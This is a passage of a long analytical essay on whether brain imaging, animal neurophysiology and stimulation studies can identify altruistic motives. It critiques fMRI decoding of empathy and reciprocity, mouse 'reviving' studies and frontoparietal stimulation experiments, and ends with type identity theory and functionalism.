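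The small sample also weakens the comparison between connectivity and regional activity. The connectivity classifier was right about only four or five more people than the regional one, and the regional result is just as uncertain. These results therefore don't establish the claim in the paper's summary that activity in the three regions contains no information about motives. One result can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. Showing that connectivity is more informative would require testing that difference directly, on a larger sample.

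The 77% is probably too high. The researchers ranked the seven components by average weight in the classifier, measured accuracy with the top one, the top two and so on, and highlighted the best result. The ranking used data from the same people whose groups the classifier then had to predict. Picking the best of several scores also tends to overstate accuracy, because the highest score is often partly due to chance. If seven classifiers all had a true accuracy of 68.4% and made independent errors, the best would score about 79% on average in a sample this size. The seven classifiers here shared components and volunteers, so the inflation should be smaller, but chance could explain some or all of the rise from 68.4% to 77%. The reported P-value of 0.0007 doesn't appear to account for this selection.

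The 68.4% figure does not have this problem because it is based on every component. The choice of the three regions shouldn't have raised it much either, because the researchers selected regions that responded to both kinds of gift, not ones that distinguished between them. The 68.4% is therefore the better estimate of how well the method works.

Even if these accuracies are correct, they would leave considerable doubt about any one person's motive. If the classifier is right 77% of the time in each group, its result has a Bayes factor of 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3. At 68.4%, the factor is about 2.2, roughly what Poldrack found for activity in Broca's area as a sign of language. If a researcher thought there was a 10% chance that someone was repaying a favour, a "reciprocity" result from the 77% classifier would raise that chance to only 27%.

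The researchers argue that connectivity clearly outperforms behaviour, citing the 83% and 64.2% in their note. The difference is about six people, and the behavioural classifier was a weak comparison. It used only how often people gave, in a task the researchers had designed so that both motives would lead to the same choices. A researcher could learn more from behaviour by changing the situation, as Batson did, for example by telling volunteers that someone had forced their partner to do the favour. People who gave to repay kindness should then give less.

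### What the classifier learned to detect

In this experiment, the researchers labelled each volunteer "empathy" or "reciprocity" according to the group they had assigned her to, not what she said about her motives. This avoids the problem of self-deception, since the researchers knew which group each volunteer was in. But it means that the classifier learned to identify the induction, and its accuracy measures how well it did so.

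The induction could have affected the brain in other ways. When a volunteer from the empathy group saw which partner she was facing, she may have remembered that person in pain. A volunteer in the reciprocity group may have remembered a favour, or felt relief. Either memory could change how the brain regions interact, even if it had no influence on the decision. Volunteers also liked the reciprocity partner more than the baseline partner, and the more they liked her, the stronger the connection from insula to striatum (a correlation of 0.59). The connection might reflect affection for a kind person rather than a wish to repay her.

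Hein and colleagues modelled only the altruistic decisions. One test would be to apply the classifier to the rounds in which volunteers kept the money. If it identified the groups equally well from these selfish decisions, it would probably be detecting a memory or feeling that the volunteers had whatever they decided. This would not be conclusive, because a volunteer who kept the money may still have wanted to repay a favour.

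The volunteers' choices give a further reason for doubt. The researchers divided them into "prosocial" and "selfish" by how often they gave to the baseline partner. The empathy induction made the selfish volunteers more generous but had no significant effect on the prosocial ones. The reciprocity induction did the reverse. So 16 of the 34 volunteers belonged to subgroups whose behaviour did not change significantly, yet the researchers labelled all 34 with the motive they had tried to induce.

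Suppose the inductions created a motive in the 18 and no motive in the 16. A perfect detector of the induced motives would classify the 18 correctly and could only guess at the others, so it would get about 26 of the 34 right, or 76%. An imperfect detector of memories could get the same score. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the errors fell mostly among the 16. She would have to interpret the result carefully, because the subgroups had only seven to nine people each, and people who already gave a lot might have acted from a new motive without giving more.

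### Whether either group was altruistic

Even if the classifier detects motives, empathy and reciprocity don't correspond to altruism and self-interest. Someone who repays a favour may want her benefactor to be better off for his own sake, but she may also be following a rule that one should return kindness, or want to stop feeling indebted. The empathy group may also have had mixed motives. Hein and colleagues took feeling bad at another's pain as a sign of empathy, but that feeling could be compassion or personal distress, and only compassion suggests concern for the other person. The shocks were already over, so the volunteers weren't giving to end an unpleasant sight. They might still have given to feel less guilty, so all the paper's results are consistent with egoism.

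The experiment shows that a researcher can predict something about a new person from her scan without asking her anything or knowing her history of giving. But the researchers needed behaviour to select the scans, since they modelled only the decisions in which people gave. They also relied on ratings and choices as evidence that the inductions had created motives. The result therefore fits the correlation argument's discovery claim, that researchers need behaviour and testimony to find the rule.

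### Adding a selfish motive to an empathic one

Hein's later work came closer to contrasting concern for others with self-interest. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* (Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues, 2022), a review by her group, describes two of these studies. In one, Saulin and colleagues again compared empathy with reciprocity, two motives that led to similar numbers of generous decisions. This time they distinguished the motives by neural measures linked to the decision process.

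In the other, Iotzov and colleagues had volunteers watch a partner in pain and then divide points between themselves and that partner. In one condition, they could also win a financial bonus by choosing generously in most rounds. The bonus is a better test for self-interest than a favour, because it gives people an obvious selfish reason to be generous. The volunteers made more generous choices when they could win it.

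The researchers analysed the choices with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until there is enough to choose one option. The bonus made evidence build up faster, and activity in the anterior insula tracked this increase. The effect was stronger in people with less empathy. When Weiß and colleagues reanalysed the data from 31 people, they found more activity in the insula and cingulate cortex during generous choices without the bonus. With the bonus, they found more activity in the temporoparietal junction, a region that researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds.

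That last result does not clearly indicate a selfish motive. Earlier studies had linked the temporoparietal junction to generosity and to overcoming selfish impulses, but here it was more active when the researchers had added a selfish reason to give. Perhaps the volunteers were resisting the bonus, thinking harder about their partners, or counting how many more generous choices they needed. The experiment shows that adding money changes brain activity, but the condition contained both motives, so its label alone doesn't show which one produced a particular gift.

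As the review describes them, these studies extend the original experiment but do not repeat its test. A direct replication would fix the connections and weights in advance and apply them to new volunteers. Ideally, it would also induce the motives differently, for example with stories instead of shocks. If the classifier identified reciprocity after both, it would be less likely that it was detecting a memory of what happened in the laboratory.

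Weiß and colleagues conclude that there is evidence, though not yet conclusive, that different brain networks underlie egoism and empathy. They note that few studies compare the two directly, and that most of those use a different task for each. Differences in brain activity may therefore come from the tasks instead of the motives.

### Detecting a game instead of a motive

*Decoding fairness motivations from multivariate brain activity patterns* (Speer and Boksem, 2020) used two tasks to separate fair people from strategic ones. The 31 participants repeatedly divided 20 euros with another player. The other player could reject the offer in the ultimatum game, leaving both with nothing, but had to accept it in the dictator game. A participant who makes a generous offer only when the other player can reject it is probably protecting their own share.

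The researchers called participants "prosocial" if their offers were similar in the two games and "selfish" if they offered much less as dictators. Nobody averaged less than 8.50 euros in the ultimatum game, so nobody was classed as prosocial for making low offers in both. This is a sensible way to distinguish motives using behaviour, and it resembles Batson's strategy of varying the situation. But people may also make equal offers because they think money should be split fairly, without necessarily caring about the other player's welfare.

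For each participant, a classifier learned to tell from brain activity which of the two games she was playing. It was more accurate for participants whose offers differed more, with a correlation of 0.48 in a network associated with self-control and 0.37 in one associated with thinking about other minds. The researchers never gave the classifier labels for motives, and they identified the selfish players from their offers.

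Another possible explanation is that a selfish player's brain activity differs between the games because she makes a different choice in each. She might choose 10 euros in one game and 2 in the other, while a prosocial player chooses 10 in both. A coloured cue marked which game it was, and one of the areas the search picked out was in the visual part of the brain, which the researchers attributed to the colours. But everyone saw the same colours, so the link with people's offers may mean that selfish players paid more attention to the cue, since it showed them whether they could safely keep more.

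Speer and Boksem also had participants play against a computer, to check whether the effect was social. In those games, neither network showed a significant correlation, which counts against a general response to the threat of rejection. But this may not rule out the simpler explanation, because the correlation in the self-control network was still 0.30, and a correlation of that size can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 31.

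The researchers suggest that selfish players used self-control to make fair offers in the ultimatum game, while prosocial players made them without effort. They acknowledge that the data would also fit if prosocial players had to control selfish impulses in both games. Under either account, prosocial players' brain activity would be similar in the two games, making it hard to tell the games apart with the classifier. The researchers prefer the first account because the second doesn't explain why prosocial players would bother to control themselves, which is a psychological argument and not a finding from the scans.

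### The evidence across the field

Orui and colleagues reviewed a wider range of evidence, up to the end of 2024. Of the 45 studies in their review, 32 used fMRI and ten recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The review did not include Hein and colleagues' experiment or Speer and Boksem's, so it does not assess those results, but it found similar weaknesses in other studies. Most of the brain-imaging studies had modest samples, and their tasks and analyses varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results statistically.

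Effects were also typically modest, and described average differences between groups better than they identified individuals. The regions that were more active in altruistic decisions, such as the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, are also active in many other kinds of social thinking. Several studies linked altruism to connections between regions, as Hein and colleagues did, but often to different connections. One found that people became more generous after compassion training if a frontal-lobe region involved in control became more closely coupled with the nucleus accumbens. Another linked charitable giving to the connection between a region involved in valuation and the insula.

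These results could all be correct, since different tasks may involve different processes. But they do not yet identify a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever someone gives from concern, which a researcher could look for in Ana's scan.

Decoding has worked much better for some other mental states. Weiskopf describes a study by Wager and colleagues in which a classifier distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity. The researchers could set the temperature and ask people how much it hurt, and people had little reason to deceive themselves about the answer. Researchers who study motives cannot set a motive the way they can set a temperature, and they cannot trust people's reports as much.

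### The decoder's dictum

Hein and colleagues concluded from their classifier's success that different motives have distinct representations in the brain. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise this kind of inference, which they call the *decoder's dictum*: if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier may use information that the brain doesn't use.

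The case for the dictum is that a brain region can pass on information only if other neurons can extract it. A simple classifier adds up weighted measurements, and a neuron does something broadly similar with its inputs. So if the classifier can extract the information, it seems that a neuron could too. But the classifier works on the scanner's measurements and will use any difference it finds there, whether or not neurons have access to that difference or use it.

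Vision provides good examples because scientists know a lot about what visual regions do. Classifiers can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from activity in the primary visual cortex. Neurons there respond to tilt, but those that respond most to different tilts sit too close together for the scanner to separate them easily, so researchers disagree about what the classifiers use. They may be using an uneven mix of neurons in each voxel, a large-scale bias in the region's map of the visual field, or responses to the pattern's edges.

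High accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier can do better in a region that is less specialised for what it decodes. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier of moving patterns was 86% accurate using activity from the primary visual cortex but only 65% accurate using activity from a region that specialises in motion. A classifier can also fail when the information is present. Recordings from single neurons in macaques showed that certain regions strongly represent the identity of a face, yet researchers could not decode it from those regions with fMRI. This is another reason not to conclude that the regional activity in Hein and colleagues' study contained no information about motives.

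The seven numbers in that study are even further from anything a neuron could receive as input, because they are estimates from a model of how regions influence one another. They may describe a real difference in how the brain produced the two kinds of gift, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the brain uses those connections to represent "reciprocity".

Ritchie and colleagues think decoding can be useful, and they recommend using a psychological theory to predict behaviour from the structure of the brain activity. For example, if a classifier separates animals from objects the way a person does, people should find it harder to categorise images whose activity falls close to the classifier's boundary. Researchers tested this and found that people responded more slowly to those images. A correlation between the classifier's accuracy and behaviour is weaker evidence, because a region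 can contain information that correlates with what a person does without guiding it.

A similar test for motives would need a theory of what each motive makes people do. For example, volunteers whose scans lay far on the reciprocity side of the boundary should decide quickly to repay a large favour, but hesitate if they learn that someone had forced their partner to do it. In a simpler result of this sort, Hein and colleagues found that people with a stronger connection from the cingulate cortex to the insula gave more often to the baseline partner, with a correlation of 0.4. That links the network to generosity, but not to one motive for it. In these tests too, the evidence that a brain pattern matters comes from behaviour, but the pattern predicts that behaviour and need not get its label from it.

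### Why a classifier's weights do not identify a cause

Weiskopf raises a related problem about the weights that a classifier assigns. People often take a heavily weighted region to be one that carries the information, but it may only help to remove noise. Suppose that region A measures a motive signal plus some noise caused by the person's breathing, and region B measures only the noise:

A = signal + noise

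B = noise

A − B = signal

The best classifier gives B as large a weight as A, though B is unrelated to the motive. Weiskopf cites a case in which the uninformative region gets twice the weight of the informative one. The large weight on the insula–striatum connection in Hein and colleagues' study therefore doesn't by itself show that the connection differs between the motives. Hein and colleagues also compared the connection directly between the groups and found a difference, which is better evidence.

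The weights may also change when researchers fit the classifier again. In a study by Rasmussen and colleagues, adjusting a setting that keeps the weights simple raised the correlation between weight maps from 0 to 0.5, but accuracy fell from about 72% to chance. If researchers choose the most accurate classifier, its weights may support a different interpretation of brain activity each time they fit it.

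Some signals are so widespread that decoding them gives little evidence of where a process happens. Weiskopf notes a study in which a classifier could detect the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major part of the brain. He also points out that classifiers are not designed to find causes and work just as well from effects. This is a serious limitation for motives, because a desire is someone's motive only if it helps cause what she does. A classifier might detect Ana's concern for the stranger perfectly without showing that she gave because of it.

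*Mental state decoders* (2024) argues that fMRI decoders cannot separate the brain's mechanisms from their by-products, that they probably can't be useful in real-world decisions, and that researchers should spend their time and money on something else. By-products can still be useful for prediction, but anyone who relies on one has to know when it stops accompanying its cause. A brain pattern that accompanies reciprocity when people remember a favour in a laboratory may not accompany it when Ana donates at home.

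To find out whether a pattern helps to cause generosity, researchers have to change it. Orui and colleagues propose using magnetic pulses to suppress the right temporoparietal junction, and predict that people would then give less in a dictator game while their basic response to rewards stayed the same. A comparable test of Hein and colleagues' result would disrupt the influence of the insula on the striatum. If that connection carries the wish to repay a favour, people should become less generous to a partner who had helped them, but not to one they had seen in pain. This would be difficult because the striatum lies deep in the brain, and researchers would again have to judge the outcome by what people gave.

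## What recordings of single cells and synapses add

Some of the difficulty in reading motives from fMRI comes from the scanner, which is slow and combines signals from many neurons. In animals, researchers can record single neurons, trace synapses, and switch chosen cells on or off. If coarse measurement were the only problem, these methods should solve it.

### Neurons that respond to another animal's reward

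In 2013, Steve Chang, Jean-François Gariépy and Michael Platt recorded neurons in rhesus monkeys that were deciding who would get juice. *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology* describes the task, in which a monkey could send juice to himself, to another monkey or to neither. Most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, signalled only the juice that the deciding monkey received himself. In the groove of the anterior cingulate cortex, most signalled only that he had missed out, whether the other monkey got the juice or nobody did.

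Other neurons in the cingulate cortex did respond to the partner's reward. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes three separate groups there: one that responded to the monkey's own juice, one to his partner's, and one to both.

fMRI could easily miss this. Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons that fire for the monkey's own juice, mixed in with 1,000 that fire equally strongly for his partner's. Either event activates 1,000 neurons, so the scanner may record the same signal both times. An electrode next to one of the cells can tell the two events apart.

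The labels in this experiment are also unusually reliable, because the researchers controlled the juice and knew who got it, but they describe outcomes, not motives. A monkey would need neurons that register when his partner gets juice whether he wanted the partner to have it, was keeping count of favours, or resented the partner's luck.

Damaging the anterior cingulate gives some evidence of what it does. In *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) taught monkeys which pictures predicted juice for whom, then tested them before and after the surgery. They concluded that monkeys need the region to form a preference for rewarding others. According to the review of the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, this result has two possible explanations. The damage may have made giving juice less rewarding, or it may have disrupted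 the monkeys' understanding of what each picture meant, in which case they might care about their partners as much as before.

### Mice that tend unconscious companions

Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 describe mice that appear to give first aid. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California presented mice with an unconscious partner. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then often bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. They did this more for partners they knew, and stopped once the partner began to move. Their actions opened the partner's airway and sped up its recovery. When the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, tongue-pulling removed it 80% of the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

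The USC team found that oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, responded differently to unconscious and active partners. Oxytocin is a hormone involved in social bonding. The mice needed both the activity of these neurons and oxytocin signalling to perform the reviving acts.

In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (2025), Sun, Wu and Hong of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied similar behaviour and recorded from the medial amygdala. Neurons there responded differently to sedated and awake partners. The researchers then used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Silencing a class of inhibitory neurons reduced grooming of the partner's head, and activating them increased it. This is better evidence of a cause than Hein and colleagues' classifier could provide, because switching the neurons on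 or off would not change the grooming if their activity were only a by-product of the process that drives it.

It remains unclear what the mice were trying to achieve. Mice can't report their motives, so researchers have to infer any motive from their behaviour and situation. In USC's announcement, one of the researchers, Huizhong Tao, argued that the tongue-pulling was not aggression, because mice rarely did it to sleeping or active partners and the recipients could use their tongues normally afterwards. The team also ran experiments to rule out curiosity and a desire for company, according to Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*. But Tao allowed that the behaviour might be an innate impulse that evolved because it helps animals survive. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist who was not involved, thought the mice were disturbed by their partners' state but were only investigating.

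Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, identified a simpler possible trigger in the USC experiment:

| Partner | Position | Grooming and mouth contact |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | On its back | Common |
| Dead | On its back | Common |
| "Sleeping" (apparently also under anaesthetic) | On its belly | Rare |
| Active | Standing or moving | Rare |

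Mice seldom lie on their backs, so the unusual posture may have drawn the subject to its partner's open mouth. The subject might then have groomed its partner and pulled out whatever it found, without meaning to revive the partner. Arakawa adds that mice also eat one another under certain conditions, and that anyone who thinks they wish to rescue should be prepared to think they wish to murder too. Researchers could test the posture explanation by laying unconscious mice on their bellies and seeing whether their partners still pulled their tongues.

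The neural results don't show which of these explanations is right. Arakawa notes that oxytocin acting on the medial amygdala can make an animal approach and investigate others. A mouse has to approach its partner before it can pull the partner's tongue, so blocking oxytocin could stop the tongue-pulling whether the mouse wanted to revive its partner or was merely drawn to the partner's mouth.

### Relief, reward and company

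Even a mouse that was trying to wake its partner might have been doing so for its own benefit. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) describes another study in which mice showed signs of stress near an anaesthetised companion. Grooming and licking helped the companion recover and also reduced the helper's stress. Hobbes explained his alms to the beggar in much the same way. But the relief could be a by-product of helping rather than the reason for it, as Butler would have pointed out. Researchers could test this with Batson's method, by giving the mouse an easy way to leave.

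A more recent study, *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), traced a circuit that makes caring for others rewarding. Mice groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries. The hormone vasopressin excited certain neurons in the amygdala, which drove these acts through the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system. Geng and colleagues call the effect "positive reinforcement". Reinforcement explains why a mouse repeats an act, but, as with reward activity in Ana's striatum, it doesn't show that the mouse acts to get the reward. A commentary on the study, *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, recommends the term "caregiving-like" and warns against equating the behaviour with human empathy.

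Some of this behaviour may have begun as parental care. The UCLA researchers reported in 2026 that mice that did more parenting also groomed stressed adults more, and that a brain area involved in parenting could raise or lower this grooming, according to an abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News. These findings are evidence about how helping evolved, but they don't show what a particular mouse wants.

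Researchers have made more progress on motives by changing the situation. In a common experiment, a rat can free another rat by opening its container, but the helper may only want company. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test in which the freed rat did not join its helper. Rats still opened the container. They had favoured members of their own group in the original test, but in this version they freed strangers from another group just as often as their own.

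The redesigned test shows that company is not the only reason rats free others. Ruzal and colleagues saw no activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, during the new test. They then altered its activity experimentally and found that rats did not need it in order to help, which behaviour alone could not have shown. This is evidence against the idea that every helpful act depends on that region. But it doesn't establish concern for the trapped rat, because the helper might want to end an upsetting sight or might just like opening the container. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* found that mice that gnawed through a paper lid, freeing a cagemate, did so because they were interested in the tube.

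### What a synapse map leaves out

Researchers published a nearly complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they could not use it to predict how activity would spread. In 2023, Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

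Researchers can fill in some of what is missing by recording activity in the same tissue that they map. The MICrONS consortium did this for about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and published the results in 2025. It recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then reconstructed around half a billion synapses. It found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected. The researchers could describe what a neuron responded to because they had chosen the videos. To find the wiring behind Ana's generosity in the same way, they would need situations in which they knew when she was motivated by concern, which is premise 3 again.

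Scientists have also used wiring to predict activity. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fruit fly's visual system from its connectome. The connectome did not specify how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, so they adjusted those properties until the model was good at detecting motion. The model then predicted activity that agreed with many earlier recordings from real flies. This suggests that a wiring diagram becomes much more informative once researchers know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen's team had good reason to think that a fly's visual system detects motion. But if someone adjusted a model of Ana's brain until it was good at promoting other people's welfare, the model would have an altruistic goal because the researcher had assumed one.

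### A system with nothing left to measure

Researchers cannot easily tell whether better data would reveal how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer to check the results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied common neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They had its complete wiring and could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors at every moment. They treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

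They first looked at the wiring. A connectome had made the simulation possible, because every transistor turns inputs into outputs in a known way. But an algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip physically has only one. The sorting reflected some real differences in what the transistors did, but did not come close to explaining how the chip computes.

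They then removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for some games and not others. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

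Recordings were misleading too. A few transistors switched in a pattern that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that those transistors were not directly related to it. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI does with a brain, they found rhythms that looked biological but were side effects of the computation. They also estimated how regions influence one another by testing whether past activity in one helps predict activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which store small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

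None of these analyses uncovered the cycle in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, though some found real parts of the system. One analysis of all the transistors at once picked out patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But the researchers could recognise these only because they already had recordings of the named signals to compare them with. Someone who found a strong pattern in a complete recording of Ana's brain would have no named signals to compare it with.

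Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Brains evolved, adapt to damage and have many kinds of cell, so a method that fails on a chip might do better on a brain. The three games were also poor tests, since each uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. So even with perfect control of the hardware, how much they could learn from an intervention depended on how well they chose the behaviour to test.

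### Whether intervention escapes the correlation problem

If a researcher changes a circuit and people give more as a result, she has found a cause of giving, not just a correlate. This answers one of the main objections to classifiers, and a defender of neural readings might reply that the correlation argument applies only to studies that observe the brain without changing it. But a cause of giving need not be a motive. Caffeine might make Ana more likely to finish the donation form without being her reason for giving.

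Researchers can change activity in the human brain by applying magnetic pulses or weak electric currents to the scalp. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (Hu, Moisa and Ruff, 2026) reviews earlier experiments of this kind. Dampening activity in part of the prefrontal cortex made people less generous. Stimulating the temporoparietal junction or a neighbouring area sometimes increased giving and sometimes reduced it. Each study targeted one region, whereas Hu and colleagues wanted to change how two regions work together.

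Their earlier recordings had shown that people were more generous when fast electrical rhythms in a frontal and a parietal region were more closely synchronised. This correlation appeared mainly when the other person already had more money. To find out whether the synchrony affects giving, they applied alternating currents to both regions in step. In the main condition, the current alternated at 72 cycles a second, in the "gamma" range. For comparison, they used a slower "alpha" current of 12 cycles a second and a sham condition with only brief bursts of current.

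They analysed data from 44 students, who each made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In 312 of these, one option gave the partner more at a cost to the student. The researchers called that option altruistic:

| Stimulation | Altruistic choices, overall | Altruistic choices when the partner had more |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 16% | 12% |
| Alpha | 14% | 10% |
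| Sham | 15% | 10% |

Each student made about 104 of these choices under each kind of stimulation, so gamma stimulation produced roughly one or two extra generous choices per person. Hu and colleagues say that stimulation can "substantially" enhance altruism, which seems too strong for an effect this small.

The effect is also uncertain. The P-values for the overall comparisons were 0.032 against alpha and 0.028 against sham, but these come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but two-tailed tests would give P-values of about 0.06, and the 95% confidence intervals just include zero. When the partner had more, the differences were significant in two-tailed tests, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations, which are small by convention. However, the researchers found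 no significant evidence that the effect depended on who had more. They also didn't record brain activity during stimulation, so they couldn't confirm that the current had synchronised the two regions.

Suppose that a larger study confirms the result. Hu and colleagues fitted a model to the choices to find out what the stimulation had changed. In the model, each student weighs the partner's money against her own, as in the formula for Ana's donations. Gamma stimulation raised the average weight on the partner's money from 0.13 to 0.15. This model explained the choices better than one in which stimulation changed how consistently people chose, or one in which people also cared about the total paid to both players.

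The researchers describe the higher weight as a stronger altruistic preference. But the weight is inferred from choices, so it is as ambiguous after stimulation as before. It might have risen because the students cared more about their partners, because giving felt better, or because they became more concerned about what the experimenters would think of them. The design of the choices, unlike anything in the brain data, does count against one other explanation, a stronger desire for equality. When the partner already had more, the altruistic option widened the gap between them, so students with a stronger desire for equality would have chosen it less often.

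Researchers could separate the other motives by combining stimulation with changes in the situation. In one version, they would tell students that the partner will receive the larger sum whatever they choose. In another, they would make the choice so private that even the experimenter could not learn it. If the students believed what they were told, the extra giving should follow one of these patterns:

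| What stimulation strengthened | Partner gets the money anyway | Nobody can learn the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner | Disappears | Remains |
| Desire for the glow of giving | Remains | Remains |
| Desire to look generous | Remains | Disappears |

An experiment like this would need roughly twice as many volunteers for the same chance of detecting a difference, because comparing the effect of stimulation in two situations is noisier than measuring it in one. It would also have to allow for other motives, such as a wish to follow a rule about sharing. But it could show that changing a particular circuit changes how much people act on a particular motive, which neither stimulation nor behaviour shows alone. Researchers would still identify the motive from what people did in the two situations.

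## What makes a brain state an altruistic motive

Suppose a researcher had a complete physical record of Ana's brain, covering every cell, synapse and chemical, and every change in them as she filled in the donation form. Whether the researcher could tell from this record why Ana gave would depend on what a motive is. If a motive is a particular kind of brain state, the researcher has to find that state, but if it is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour, the researcher has to work out what Ana's brain states do. Philosophers have defended both, usually with pain as their example, and the views have different consequences for the correlation argument.

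### A motive as a kind of brain state

According to the *type identity theory*, every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. On this view, wanting a stranger to recover for his own sake might be a certain pattern of neural activity, N. Giving money would be evidence of N, not part of it. Ana could have N without ever helping anyone or mentioning her concern, and a scanner that detected N would then detect a desire that her behaviour did not reveal.

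However, the researcher would still have to find out which pattern N is, because the theory doesn't specify it. One argument for type identity is that if certain mental states and brain states regularly occur together, the best explanation is that they are the same. The philosopher Brandon Towl has questioned this argument, but even if it is sound, somebody has to observe the correlations first.

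A more serious objection is that different kinds of brain might support the same mental state. The type identity theory seems to entail that creatures with brains unlike ours can't share our beliefs and desires, however similar they are in behaviour and internal organisation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes. That is hard to believe of an octopus in pain, and the problem may arise between people too, if Ana's concern for strangers involves different circuits from her sister's. Nathan and Del Pinal, in *Mapping the Mind*, describe the consensus in philosophy of science that one-to-one links between levels are rare. The more usual link has this form:

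desire ↔ N₁ or N₂ or … or Nₙ

A researcher who knew only about N₁, and didn't find it in Ana, could not conclude that Ana lacked the desire.

### A motive as a role

*Functionalism* holds that a state is a desire because of what it does, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a mental state's role by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Ana's desire for the stranger's recovery would be a state that tends to grow stronger when she hears of his illness, and that leads her to give if she believes giving will help. An octopus could have a state with the same role, although its brain is very different.

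Although the role includes behaviour, a person may be able to have a desire without showing it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about pain. He was arguing against behaviourism, the view that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. He imagined a community of "Super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do, but have trained themselves not to wince or cry out. In a more extreme version, they never admit to being in pain. If this is possible, then pain is not the same as any pattern of pain behaviour.

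Functionalists can accept the example, because pain also affects other mental states. It makes a Super-Spartan want the pain to stop, and it would make him wince if he cared less about appearing calm. Concern for others can be hidden in the same way. Suppose Ana had grown up in a community that considered it shameful to help strangers, and she wanted this stranger to recover but never helped him or spoke about it. She would have an altruistic ultimate desire but no altruistic motive, because a motive has to help cause an act. She would seem indifferent to anyone watching, but the record of her brain might show one state inclining her to donate and another holding her back.

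### Whether functionalism limits what a scan can show

Levin and Aharon reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Yakir Levin is a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, and Itzhak Aharon was at the Hebrew University's Center for Rationality when their paper appeared in 2011. They accept that careful reverse inference can help with questions that are difficult to answer from behaviour alone. They ask whether it could ever answer questions that behavioural methods *cannot* answer, and argue as follows:

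1. If type identity is true, it could.
2. Type identity is untenable, for reasons that strongly support functionalism.
3. If functionalism is true, it could not.
4. So reverse inference can't exceed the limits of behavioural methods.

Many philosophers would accept the second premise because of the evidence that one mental state can correspond to many brain states. The third premise is more doubtful, depending on what "behavioural methods" covers. If it means observing what people do, the premise is false, because a brain record could contain information about dispositions that a person never gets to act on.

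Suppose instead that behavioural methods cover everything a person would do in every possible situation. No researcher could run that many tests, but even if one could, they might not be enough. Imagine that Ana wants strangers to recover for their own sake, while Beth ultimately wants only pleasure. Beth is also certain, whatever the evidence, that a stranger's recovery will please her exactly as much as it matters to Ana, even if Beth never hears about it. Ana and Beth would make the same choices in every situation. But in Beth's brain, unlike Ana's, the desire for the recovery depends on a desire for pleasure and a belief that the recovery will bring it. According to functionalism, relations between mental states are part of their roles, so the two women have different motives. A complete record could reveal this difference, though no behavioural test would.

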